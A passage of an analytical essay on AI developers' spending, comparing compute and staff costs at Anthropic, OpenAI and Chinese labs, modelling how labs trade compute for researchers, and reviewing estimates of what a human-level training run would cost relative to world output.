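| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
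|---|---|---|---|
| Total operating expenses | $3.3bn | $17.0bn | $17.5bn |
| Compute's share | 72% | 53% | 56% |
| Staff's share | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| Everything else | 12% | 29% | 34% |

Compute fell from about 73% of spending in 2024 to 58% in 2025, even though the compute bill grew enormously. Other costs grew faster, from $0.4 billion in the first half of 2025 to $4.9 billion in the first half of 2026. They reached $6.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including the donation match. A falling compute share at a company like this can reflect the sales, legal and other costs of a large business, so it does not necessarily mean that people have become more important in its research.

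### Pay per employee

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. In *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculates that the average employee cost $106,920 a month in the third quarter. This is equivalent to $1.28 million a year, of which about $830,000 is stock-based pay and $450,000 is everything else. Kabir divides by the number of employees at the end of the quarter. The company was hiring quickly, so the average number was lower and the true cost per person somewhat higher.

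That is almost four times the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues assumed for researchers on models from 2020 to 2023. The comparison is loose because their figure is a median for research staff, while Anthropic's is a mean for all staff, from founders to office workers. A few very large share awards can raise a mean. Still, the comparison suggests that higher pay has offset much of the growth in compute spending. If researchers still cost what they did in 2022, compute spending would exceed staff costs by much more.

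Compute spending per employee is a measure of the shift that doesn't depend on pay. In 2024, Anthropic spent $2.6 million on compute for each person it employed at the end of that year. At its third-quarter rate in 2026, it was spending $7.4 million a year per employee, nearly three times as much. In 2016, OpenAI spent more than $135,000 on pay and less than $80,000 on computing and everything else for each of its 52 employees. Comparing that with Anthropic in 2026 mixes two companies, but the difference is large enough to be meaningful anyway. Average pay is about nine times higher at Anthropic, while compute spending per employee is around a hundred times higher.

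The recorded expense can also differ greatly from what employees gain. Under US accounting rules, a company normally values a share award on the day it grants it and spreads that amount over the period the employee has to stay. Later rises in the share price do not add to the expense. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. An employee who received shares at the earlier date could therefore have gained more than ten times the recorded expense, even after allowing for new shares issued in between. In February 2026 Anthropic also arranged for current and former employees to sell $5–6 billion of their shares, more than its entire staff cost for the first nine months of the year. Outside investors usually fund such sales, so most of the money never appears as a staff cost.

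The company's expense is still the better measure of what AI development costs. The gain matters because it affects how much a rival must offer to hire someone away.

### Record pay packages against the totals

The largest individual offers are a small part of company spending. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after one year, in September 2026. A billion dollars would cover 59% of Anthropic's staff costs for a quarter, or about nine days of its compute at the third-quarter rate.

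Packages of this size normally pay out over several years, mostly in shares, and an employee who leaves early gives up much of the money. A $1 billion package spread over four years would have cost Meta $250 million a year. Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was about $72 billion, nearly 300 times as much. Meta would need to make dozens of such hires to visibly change its split between staff and compute.

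Early in OpenAI's history, one person's pay could noticeably affect the split between compute and staff costs. The New York Times found that OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, about a sixth of its spending that year. The largest reported pay packages have grown several-hundredfold since then, but AI companies' budgets have grown by more.

The average cost per employee is a better guide to total staff costs than the record pay package. Anthropic's 5,300 employees, at an average of $1.28 million each, cost $6.8 billion a year, more than any single package could add. The highest offers could still raise total staff costs indirectly if companies have to increase everyone else's pay to match.

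### MiniMax, Z.ai and a check on Epoch AI's estimate

Chinese developers provide a comparison with much smaller budgets. Epoch AI broke down the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai from their listing documents, and combined press reports to make a similar estimate for Anthropic:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4,100m | $142m | $183m |
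| Compute for customers | $2,700m | $38m | $9m |
| Staff | $2,900m, with other costs | $48m | $72m |
| Other | – | $86m | $48m |
| **Total** | **$9,700m** | **$314m** | **$312m** |
| Compute's share | 70% | 57% | 61% |
| Staff's share | – | 15% | 23% |
| Compute ÷ staff | – | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Evidence | Leaked and estimated | Filed | Filed |

The Chinese companies' ratios are close to Anthropic's 3.9 for the first nine months of 2026, even though Anthropic's compute bill was about a hundred times larger than either company's, so scale alone evidently does not determine the split. The MiniMax figures call for caution, because Denain and Wu give almost the same research compute for twelve months as the table gives for nine. The two analyses must differ in either the period they cover or what they count.

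Epoch AI concluded in *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* that compute cost these companies more than salaries, marketing and all other spending combined. It left out OpenAI because reports on that company's finances were less clear, but said compute was probably the largest expense there too.

Anthropic's later filing makes it possible to test the estimate for that company:

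| Anthropic in 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Draft prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5bn | $4.6bn |
| Compute | $6.8bn | $7.3bn |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9bn | $5.3bn |
| Total spending | $9.7bn | $12.65bn |
| Compute's share | 70% | 58% |

Epoch AI's estimate of compute spending was only 7% too low, which is impressive for a figure compiled from press reports. But Epoch AI overestimated compute's share of the budget by twelve percentage points, because the rest of the budget was nearly twice its estimate. It was still right that compute exceeded all other spending combined.

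The error probably came from the total, which Epoch AI calculated by adding Anthropic's projected revenue to its projected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Companies often leave stock-based pay and one-off costs out of such figures. Anthropic had a very large one-off cost in 2025, when it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. If the projection excluded both stock-based pay and the settlement, they could explain most of the gap. Epoch AI called its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because second-hand reports leave the accounting unclear.

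The settlement also makes it harder to estimate staff costs from the $5.3 billion that was not compute. If Anthropic booked the whole settlement in 2025, staff costs were at most about $3.8 billion, and the ratio of compute to staff costs for the year was at least 1.9.

### Research without the customers

The growth in customers is the biggest complication in comparing these figures over time. OpenAI had almost no customers in 2016 and few in 2022. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, thirteen times as much as a year earlier.

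The balance between research and serving customers must have changed quickly, judging by compute spending per dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. In the third quarter it spent 58 cents. In early 2025, either most of the compute spending went to research or the company was selling its product at a heavy loss. By 2026, serving customers could have taken up most of the bill.

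The two Chinese companies report research compute separately. MiniMax spent 3.0 times as much on research compute as on staff, compared with 3.8 times for all compute. At Z.ai, which had few sales, the ratios were closer, at 2.5 for research compute and 2.7 for all compute. Staff costs here include salespeople and administrators, so the ratio of research compute to research staff alone would be higher.

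Anthropic's spending on research compute has to be inferred. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate relied on a reported gross margin of 40%, meaning 60% of revenue went on serving customers. If the same margin held in the first half of that year, Anthropic spent $0.7 billion on compute to serve customers and $1.6 billion on compute for research, or 3.0 times the cost of staff.

Nothing comparable is known for 2026, but the effect of different assumptions is easy to work out for the third quarter:

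| Assumed cost of serving customers | Research compute | Research compute ÷ staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of revenue | $6.5bn | 3.8 |
| 30% of revenue | $4.8bn | 2.8 |
| 40% of revenue | $3.1bn | 1.8 |

So outsiders lack the number they would need to tell whether the research ratio has risen or fallen since early 2025. The rise in the whole-company ratio from 4.3 to 5.8 is therefore weak evidence that research itself has become more compute-heavy. Sacra similarly notes that dividing revenue by total compute does not give a gross margin, because the compute figure includes more than customer requests.

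OpenAI's 2024 figures also suggest that people remained a substantial research cost two years after the 2022 projection. The company spent about $7 billion on compute, including $5 billion for research, and its stock-based pay came to $4.4 billion. With salaries added, staff may well have cost as much as research compute. The staff total includes people outside research, so it does not contradict the somewhat lower staff shares that Cottier and colleagues found for single models.

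### Chips on someone else's books

Whether a company rents or buys its chips also affects the figures. Anthropic has mostly rented its computing, which it records as an expense in the period of use. Its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), about 5% of its compute expense, so the expense is a good guide to the real cost for now. The company has begun to buy chips for some data centres that others operate. As it buys more, it will pay for chips before their cost appears as an expense.

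The split between compute and staff is much harder to measure for AI laboratories inside large companies. Google DeepMind's UK company publishes accounts that include its employees' pay, but Google owns the data centres and chips. The accounts may cover only part of the computing that DeepMind's researchers use, which could make the laboratory look far more labour-intensive than it is. They would also leave out DeepMind staff employed elsewhere, such as in the United States.

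Meta can use the same data centres to train language models and to select the posts and advertisements people see. Its total capital expenditure is public, but dividing it by the pay of AI researchers would greatly overstate the ratio of compute to staff costs in AI development, because much of the equipment serves other products. Dividing Meta's whole compute bill by its whole payroll would not give that ratio either, since most of its employees do not develop AI models.

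xAI presents the opposite problem. It owns large computing sites and is now part of SpaceX, whose staff costs also include the people who build rockets and satellites. Comparing the combined company's payroll with its spending on chips would understate how far compute costs exceed AI staff costs, while counting chip purchases in a year of rapid building would overstate the yearly cost of compute. The ratio of compute to staff costs at these three developers can't be compared with Anthropic's unless each parent company reports the costs of its AI staff and the computing they use separately from its other costs.

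## Why the split between compute and staff moves

A lab can reach the same research result with different mixes of compute and people. It can test hundreds of ideas on its chips and keep the ones that work, or it can employ more researchers to work out in advance which ideas are worth testing. How it splits its budget therefore depends on what compute and researchers cost, and on how easily one can replace the other.

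### The spending ratio

Economists often describe such a choice with a constant-elasticity production function. Let K be the amount of research compute, L the number of researchers and F the research output they produce together:

F = [a × K^((s−1)/s) + (1−a) × L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily a lab swaps one input for the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use s% more compute per researcher.

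Let r be the price of a unit of compute and w the yearly cost of a researcher. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much output as the last dollar spent on researchers. Otherwise the lab could move a dollar from one to the other and gain. For this function, that condition is:

(a/(1−a)) × (K/L)^(−1/s) = r/w

Solving for compute per researcher gives K/L = (a/(1−a))^s × (w/r)^s. Multiplying both sides by r/w turns quantities into spending:

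rK/wL = (a/(1−a))^s × (w/r)^(s−1)

Suppose w/r rises tenfold, because pay doubles while the price of compute falls to a fifth, and that the lab began by spending equal amounts on each:

| s | Compute per researcher | Compute spending ÷ staff spending | Compute's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 | 24% |
| 1 | × 10 | unchanged | 50% |
| 1.5 | × 32 | × 3.2 | 76% |

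When compute gets cheaper, the lab buys more of it but pays less for each unit. When s is above 1, compute and staff are what economists call substitutes, and the extra quantity outweighs the lower price, so compute's share rises. When s is below 1, they are complements, and compute's share falls. When s is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and compute's share stays at a.

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers since 2016, and AI companies now spend far more on compute relative to staff. Under the formula, these two changes alone would imply that s is above 1.

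### Experiments that grow with the models

That inference holds only if a unit of compute is as useful for research now as it was ten years ago, which may not be true. A method that improves a small model can fail in a large one, so a lab that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn anything useful. Informative experiments can therefore become more expensive even as the price of a FLOP falls.

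Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, allow for this by replacing K in the production function with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model. If T is the compute that trains the frontier model, that number is x × K/T. The factor x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If an experiment at one-thousandth of full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. The price of one experiment is then rT/x, and the spending ratio becomes:

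rK/wL = (a/(1−a))^s × (wx/rT)^(s−1)

Suppose again that w/r rises tenfold, but the frontier model now takes a hundred times as much compute to train. An experiment then becomes ten times as expensive relative to a researcher. Compute spending relative to staff spending roughly triples if s is 0.5 and falls to about a third if s is 1.5. In the first example, these two results were the other way round, so compute's share can rise whether the inputs replace each other easily or poorly.

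The second explanation fits the history of costs fairly well. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of a frontier training run, which is also the cost of a full-size experiment, has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Average pay was about nine times as high at Anthropic in 2026 as at OpenAI in 2016, an increase of 25% a year. A full-size experiment has therefore become almost twice as expensive relative to an employee every year. If researchers have learned to extrapolate from ever smaller tests, x has grown and the real increase was slower.

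### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure s from what leading labs did. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do the work of researchers could keep speeding up AI research without more chips, which is much harder if the two inputs are complements. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and give 27 observations, each for one company in one year:

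- **Staff:** headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, which does not separate researchers from other employees.
- **Pay:** financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, they used job adverts, salary websites, visa records and news reports.
- **Price of compute:** cloud rental rates, adjusted for the speed of the chips each company was probably using.
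- **Experimental compute:** one-third of each company's training compute, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Taking logarithms of the equation for K/L gives a straight line with slope s. The first version of the estimate finds s from how much compute per employee rises when w/r rises. The second version also controls for the amount of training compute, to allow for growing experiments. Both compare each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result.

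| Sample or method | s, compute | s, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In the first version, compute and researchers are strong substitutes. In the second they are almost perfect complements, since an elasticity can't be negative and −0.10 is statistically no different from zero. Even allowing for guesswork in the data, the 95% ranges are about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. These don't overlap, so random error does not explain the disagreement. Which estimate to trust depends on which version of the production function is right, and Whitfill and Wu say this is not obvious. They note that the first is based on better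 data, but that adding training compute should not have changed the slope if the first version were correct.

Both numbers have problems beyond the small sample. The estimate of 2.58 is hard to reconcile with company accounts. If the price of a FLOP fell to only a fifth between 2016 and 2026 while pay rose ninefold, w/r rose 45-fold, and an elasticity of 2.58 would have multiplied the ratio of compute to staff spending by about 400. The ratio went from under 0.6 at OpenAI in 2016 to 5.8 at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, and the later figure includes compute for customers. A tenfold rise would imply an elasticity of about 1.6. A robustness check that calculates compute prices differently also lowers the estimate to 0.89, which would make compute and staff slight complements.

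For the estimate near zero, Whitfill and Wu set experimental compute to a third of training compute in every company and year, which in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the very close fit (the equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data). The one-third ratio itself is doubtful, since Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Much of what the paper treats as training was therefore experimentation.

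### Estimates and replies since then

Later work has mostly assumed a value for s instead of measuring one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven other economists, calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". It proposes a better test, in which a lab would give its teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so the paper also offers alternatives. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much faster they would move with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

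*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The value comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy. Models of this kind draw on how capital and labour replace each other across whole economies. The value also applies to a different pair of inputs, human researchers and the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so its 0.61 does not settle the disagreement between the two 2025 estimates.

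Others doubt that figures from the wider economy apply. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that thinking can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than one input replaces another in other fields. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought that more thinking could get considerably more out of limited compute, through better-designed experiments, smaller tests and work on improvements that need no large experiments. These ways of saving compute all raise the x in the formula.

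*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) took the opposite extreme and treated experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, partly because this simplifies the mathematics. In reply to a comment on the 2025 estimates, Whitfill agreed that s may change over time, which would make any figure from 2014–2024 a poor guide to later years.

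The spending split gives some indication of how much each input adds to research output, even if s is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimises its costs and doubling both inputs doubles output, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the lab uses 1% more of that input. If compute takes two-thirds of a research budget and staff one-third, as the estimates of Cottier and colleagues roughly suggest, 10% more compute adds about 7% to research output and 10% more staff adds about 3%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. In research and development generally, by contrast, labour accounts for around 70% of spending, according to the US National Science Foundation data that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses. However, the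 shares will be misleading if a lab misjudges its needs, and part of its compute budget may go towards securing chips before rivals do.

### Why pay rises with compute

The formula takes pay as given, which is reasonable for one small lab. But in an industry short of experienced researchers, pay also depends on how much compute the industry has. If a lab spends $1 million a year on experiments, a researcher who can get 10% more out of them than the next-best candidate is worth an extra $100,000 a year. If it spends $10 million, the same researcher is worth an extra $1 million. Offers from rival labs with large clusters push pay up towards that value.

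The production function shows how far this could go. If the number of researchers cannot grow, the condition for the cheapest mix determines their pay:

w/r = ((1−a)/a) × (K/L)^(1/s)

Suppose compute per researcher rises tenfold and the price of compute stays the same. With s at 1.5, pay rises 4.6-fold, so the ratio of compute spending to staff spending rises 2.2-fold, compared with tenfold if pay had stayed the same. With s at 1, pay rises tenfold and the ratio does not change. With s below 1, pay rises more than tenfold and the staff share of spending grows.

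This can explain why Anthropic's staff costs, raised by pay in shares, grew even faster than its compute costs in the year to mid-2026. Hiring and the company's higher valuation also contributed, so the accounts don't show how much of the growth came from scarcity.

The supply of researchers responds to high pay. Headcounts at leading labs have grown by a factor of two to three a year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. This growth should hold down pay for skills that newcomers can learn quickly. Experience with the largest training runs probably spreads more slowly, because only a few companies have large enough clusters.

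Rising pay also makes s harder to measure. Better tools or methods could make each researcher more valuable and also let each one use more compute. Pay and compute per researcher would then rise together, which could look in a statistical estimate as if labs were replacing expensive people with cheap chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to remove this problem by using only the part of pay that follows local wages for skilled workers. Those wages should affect a lab's use of compute only through what the lab has to pay. The resulting estimates, in the last row of their results above, changed little, although local wages predict pay less well in the second version.

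### Compute that does staff work

So far K has meant compute for experiments. Labs now also use compute to run AI agents, programs that write code, start experiments and look for faults with limited supervision. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide research inputs into people, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs these agents. They found no data on what share of research budgets labs spend on this inference compute.

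Spending on AI agents counts as compute in a lab's accounts. If a lab uses agents for work it would otherwise have hired an engineer to do, compute's share of costs rises even though the work is the same. A single elasticity cannot describe this well, because agents may replace people easily while neither can replace experiments. The measured s would then depend on whether the added compute runs agents or experiments.

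Tadepalli models the replacement of people task by task. As AI becomes able to do more research tasks, weight in the production function moves from staff to compute. Lower prices for AI work shift spending back towards staff. If AI can do 80% of tasks at the same price as people, it accounts for 80% of combined spending on human and AI researchers. If it does them at a tenth of the price, the same algebra gives it a share of 62% when s, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.61. Its share falls because the tasks that only people can do become a bottleneck, and labs keep spending money on them.

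Figures from Anthropic's prospectus, reported in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026), show that the company's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, exceeded monthly staff costs excluding stock-based pay for the first time in April 2026. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Staff costs averaged about $170 million a month in the first half of the year without stock-based pay and $525 million with it, so in April the Claude use was probably still worth around a third of full staff costs.

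List price includes a margin to cover research, sales and profit, while Anthropic pays only for the chips, power and other running costs. In the second quarter of 2026, its entire compute bill, including research, was 48 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, usage with a list price of $170 million would cost Anthropic at most about $80 million, and less if customers typically pay below list price.

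The growth figure supports the same conclusion. If usage grew 250-fold over eight months at a steady rate, it doubled every month and reached more than $5 billion at list price in September. Anthropic's whole compute bill averaged $3.3 billion a month that quarter, so either growth slowed after April or the list price is far above the cost, and probably both.

List price can still be informative when chips are scarce. If Anthropic uses capacity internally that paying customers would have filled, its loss may be close to what those customers would have paid. The lost revenue does not appear in the accounts as a cost.

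OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives comparable figures for its research organisation. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices (the prices outside developers pay). For the top tenth, the figure was more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these amounts come to $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. The second is more than the average cost of an Anthropic employee, including shares. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had run for less time in total than people worked. Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent can spend hours on a failed approach.

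### Whether this speeds research

The labs report large gains in the parts of research that are easiest to count. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. A METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, gave a range of 1.4 to 2. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

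One of Anthropic's experiments allows a rough comparison of the costs of AI agents and human researchers. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, two people for a week cost about $49,000, or $17,000 excluding pay in shares. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

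Faster staff do not make the whole of research equally fast. If compute takes two-thirds of the research budget at the outset, and the amount of compute stays fixed while every researcher produces four times as much, the production function gives:

| s | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| 1 | × 1.6 |
| 1.5 | × 1.7 |
| 2.58 | × 1.8 |

Even at the highest estimate of s, a fourfold gain in staff productivity less than doubles research output. The calculation does not account for agents choosing better experiments, which would also make compute more productive. OpenAI similarly expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, although many of its staff believe that agents are speeding up research. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of compute had also grown.

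Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. They calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9%, and that this figure is rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers describe the calibration as "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the pace of algorithmic progress.

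A researcher who produces four times as much for the same pay has the same effect on the budget as one who costs a quarter as much. This doubles the ratio of compute spending to staff spending if s is 0.5, even before counting the agents' own compute, and halves it if s is 1.5. If competition for researchers also raises their pay fourfold, they receive the gain and the split doesn't change.

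## The estimate that a human-level training run would cost a large share of world output

Staff costs hardly matter to this argument, because a training run priced in trillions of dollars would spend almost all of the money on computing. The claim that such a run would take a large share of world output rests on four premises:

1. Training a human-level AI takes F FLOP.
2. One dollar buys p FLOP.
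3. The developer buys the whole run at a single date's prices and uses that date's algorithms.
4. The world's yearly output is worth Y dollars.

A training run that needs F operations, at p operations per dollar, costs F/p dollars, and its share of world output Y is F/(pY). Y is $128 trillion, and switching to purchasing power parity would change it by less than a factor of two. Outsiders can also estimate p to within about a factor of two. Central estimates of F range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on F.

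### What a dollar buys in 2026

The price of computation follows from a chip's speed, its utilisation (the fraction of top speed it averages during training) and its hourly rent:

p = speed × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly price

The invented lab's chips, roughly H100s rented at $2 an hour, gave 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Newer chips do more work per hour but cost more to rent. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation and an assumed rent of $4 an hour, it gives 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Training with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, could raise that to 1.6 × 10¹⁸.

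Two other calculations give similar results. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $490 million, or 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The one-gigawatt data centre that Epoch AI priced costs about $8.5 billion a year over five years. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site holds 500,000 chips. If these are B200s running at 40% utilisation, the owner would get 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar before any profit.

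Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) put the price of compute in 2020 at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and Epoch AI used 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2023. A reasonable round figure for 2026 is therefore 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

At the 2026 price, a whole year's world output would buy 1.3 × 10³² FLOP:

| Training requirement (F) | Cost | Compared with a year's world output |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | $1 billion | 0.0008% |
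| 10³⁰ | $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| 10³² | $100 trillion | 78% |
| 10³⁶ | $1 million trillion | 7,800 times |

A training run would cost 1% of world output at 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,600 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the whole research programme costs ten times as much as its final runs, the threshold drops to 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The formula also treats p as fixed, although an order worth a tenth of world output would probably raise chip prices.

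### Estimates based on the size of the brain

Most estimates of F start from the human brain, because it was the only working example of human-level intelligence that forecasters had.

Dewey uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP for one second of brain activity, taken from a review of the neuroscience. If a neural network does about 10 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, it needs 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters to do as much computation in one pass as the brain does in a second. Dewey roughly doubles this parameter count because training on an efficient budget stops before a model has learned everything its size allows, so the model must be larger to perform equally well. Such models would need between 10¹² and 10²⁶ training examples. Training compute is roughly parameters times examples, so the extremes give a range of 10²⁴ to 10⁴² FLOP.

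Dewey estimates how much computation future budgets could buy, without choosing a figure from this range. At future prices of 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion would pay for runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP. Dewey concludes that there is a reasonable chance of matching people on all but the tasks hardest to train, most clearly with a project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes 20 to 50 years ahead.

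The $100 billion estimate is evidence against the large-share claim, since it is only 0.08% of 2026 world output. But it depends on computing becoming cheaper, because $100 billion buys only 10²⁹ FLOP at 2026 prices. The estimate assumes no significant improvement in algorithms after 2021. It also treats a brain-sized model as an upper bound, because most tasks probably use only a small part of the brain.

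*Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* (Liu, 2023) uses a simpler calculation. It assumes that a human-level language model would have one parameter for each of the 10¹⁵ connections between neurons in the brain. It then calculates the compute from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's performance to its size and training data. DeepMind derived the best-known scaling law, Chinchilla, from more than 400 models in 2022. In Liu's version, the most efficient run for a model with N parameters takes about 100 × N² FLOP. For 10¹⁵ parameters, that is 10³² FLOP, which would cost 78% of world output at 2026 prices.

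The run would need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ tokens of text, or about 100 billion books. The formula squares the number of parameters, so the result depends heavily on the assumption of one parameter per connection. If a tenth as many parameters were enough, the run would cost 0.8% of world output.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020) made a much more detailed estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, if researchers had two to five years to work out how. She used six "anchors", each a different way to relate the brain to a training run, and gave each a probability.

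The **lifetime anchor** starts with the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI models learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Infants may also start with evolved abilities. She then reduced the probability of very low values, reasoning that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have trained a human-level model. That raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

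The three **neural-network anchors** start with a model that does ten times as much computation as the brain, and assume that it needs as much data as ordinary neural networks of its size:

F = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. The effective horizon is how much experience a model must process to show whether a change has made it better or worse. This is very short when a model predicts the next word, because the right answer follows at once. It could be years if the model is learning a skill whose results take years to appear.

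With 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and a 32-second horizon, Cotra's median of 10³¹ FLOP implies about 3 × 10¹³ examples. Extending the horizon to a year multiplies the total by a million, to 10³⁷ FLOP. Her median for long horizons is higher, at 10³⁸ FLOP, because she combined wide probability distributions instead of single values.

The **genome anchor** keeps the brain-sized computation and a horizon of several years, but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. A model with fewer parameters needs fewer examples. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact model.

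The **evolution anchor** is an estimate of all the computation done by animal nervous systems since neurons first evolved. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each doing about as much computation as a small worm, or 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median F | Probability | Cost at 2026 prices, compared with a year's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
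| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 0.008% |
| Neural network, seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 7.8% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 23 times |
| Neural network, hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 230 times |
| Neural network, months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 780,000 times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 780 million times |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. With her probabilities, the middle of the combined distribution is close to the fourth row. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, notes that using that row's anchor alone would barely change her forecast.

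The average of the distribution is not useful for estimating a budget, because almost all of it comes from the evolution anchor, which describes a training run that no developer would pay for.

### Davidson's higher estimate

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses a median estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP for training with 2020 algorithms, which would cost 7,800 years of world output at 2026 prices. His target, which is more demanding than Cotra's, is AI that could perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and that organisations could profitably put to work within a year if they made it a priority. He estimates 10³² FLOP for AI that could do 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020.

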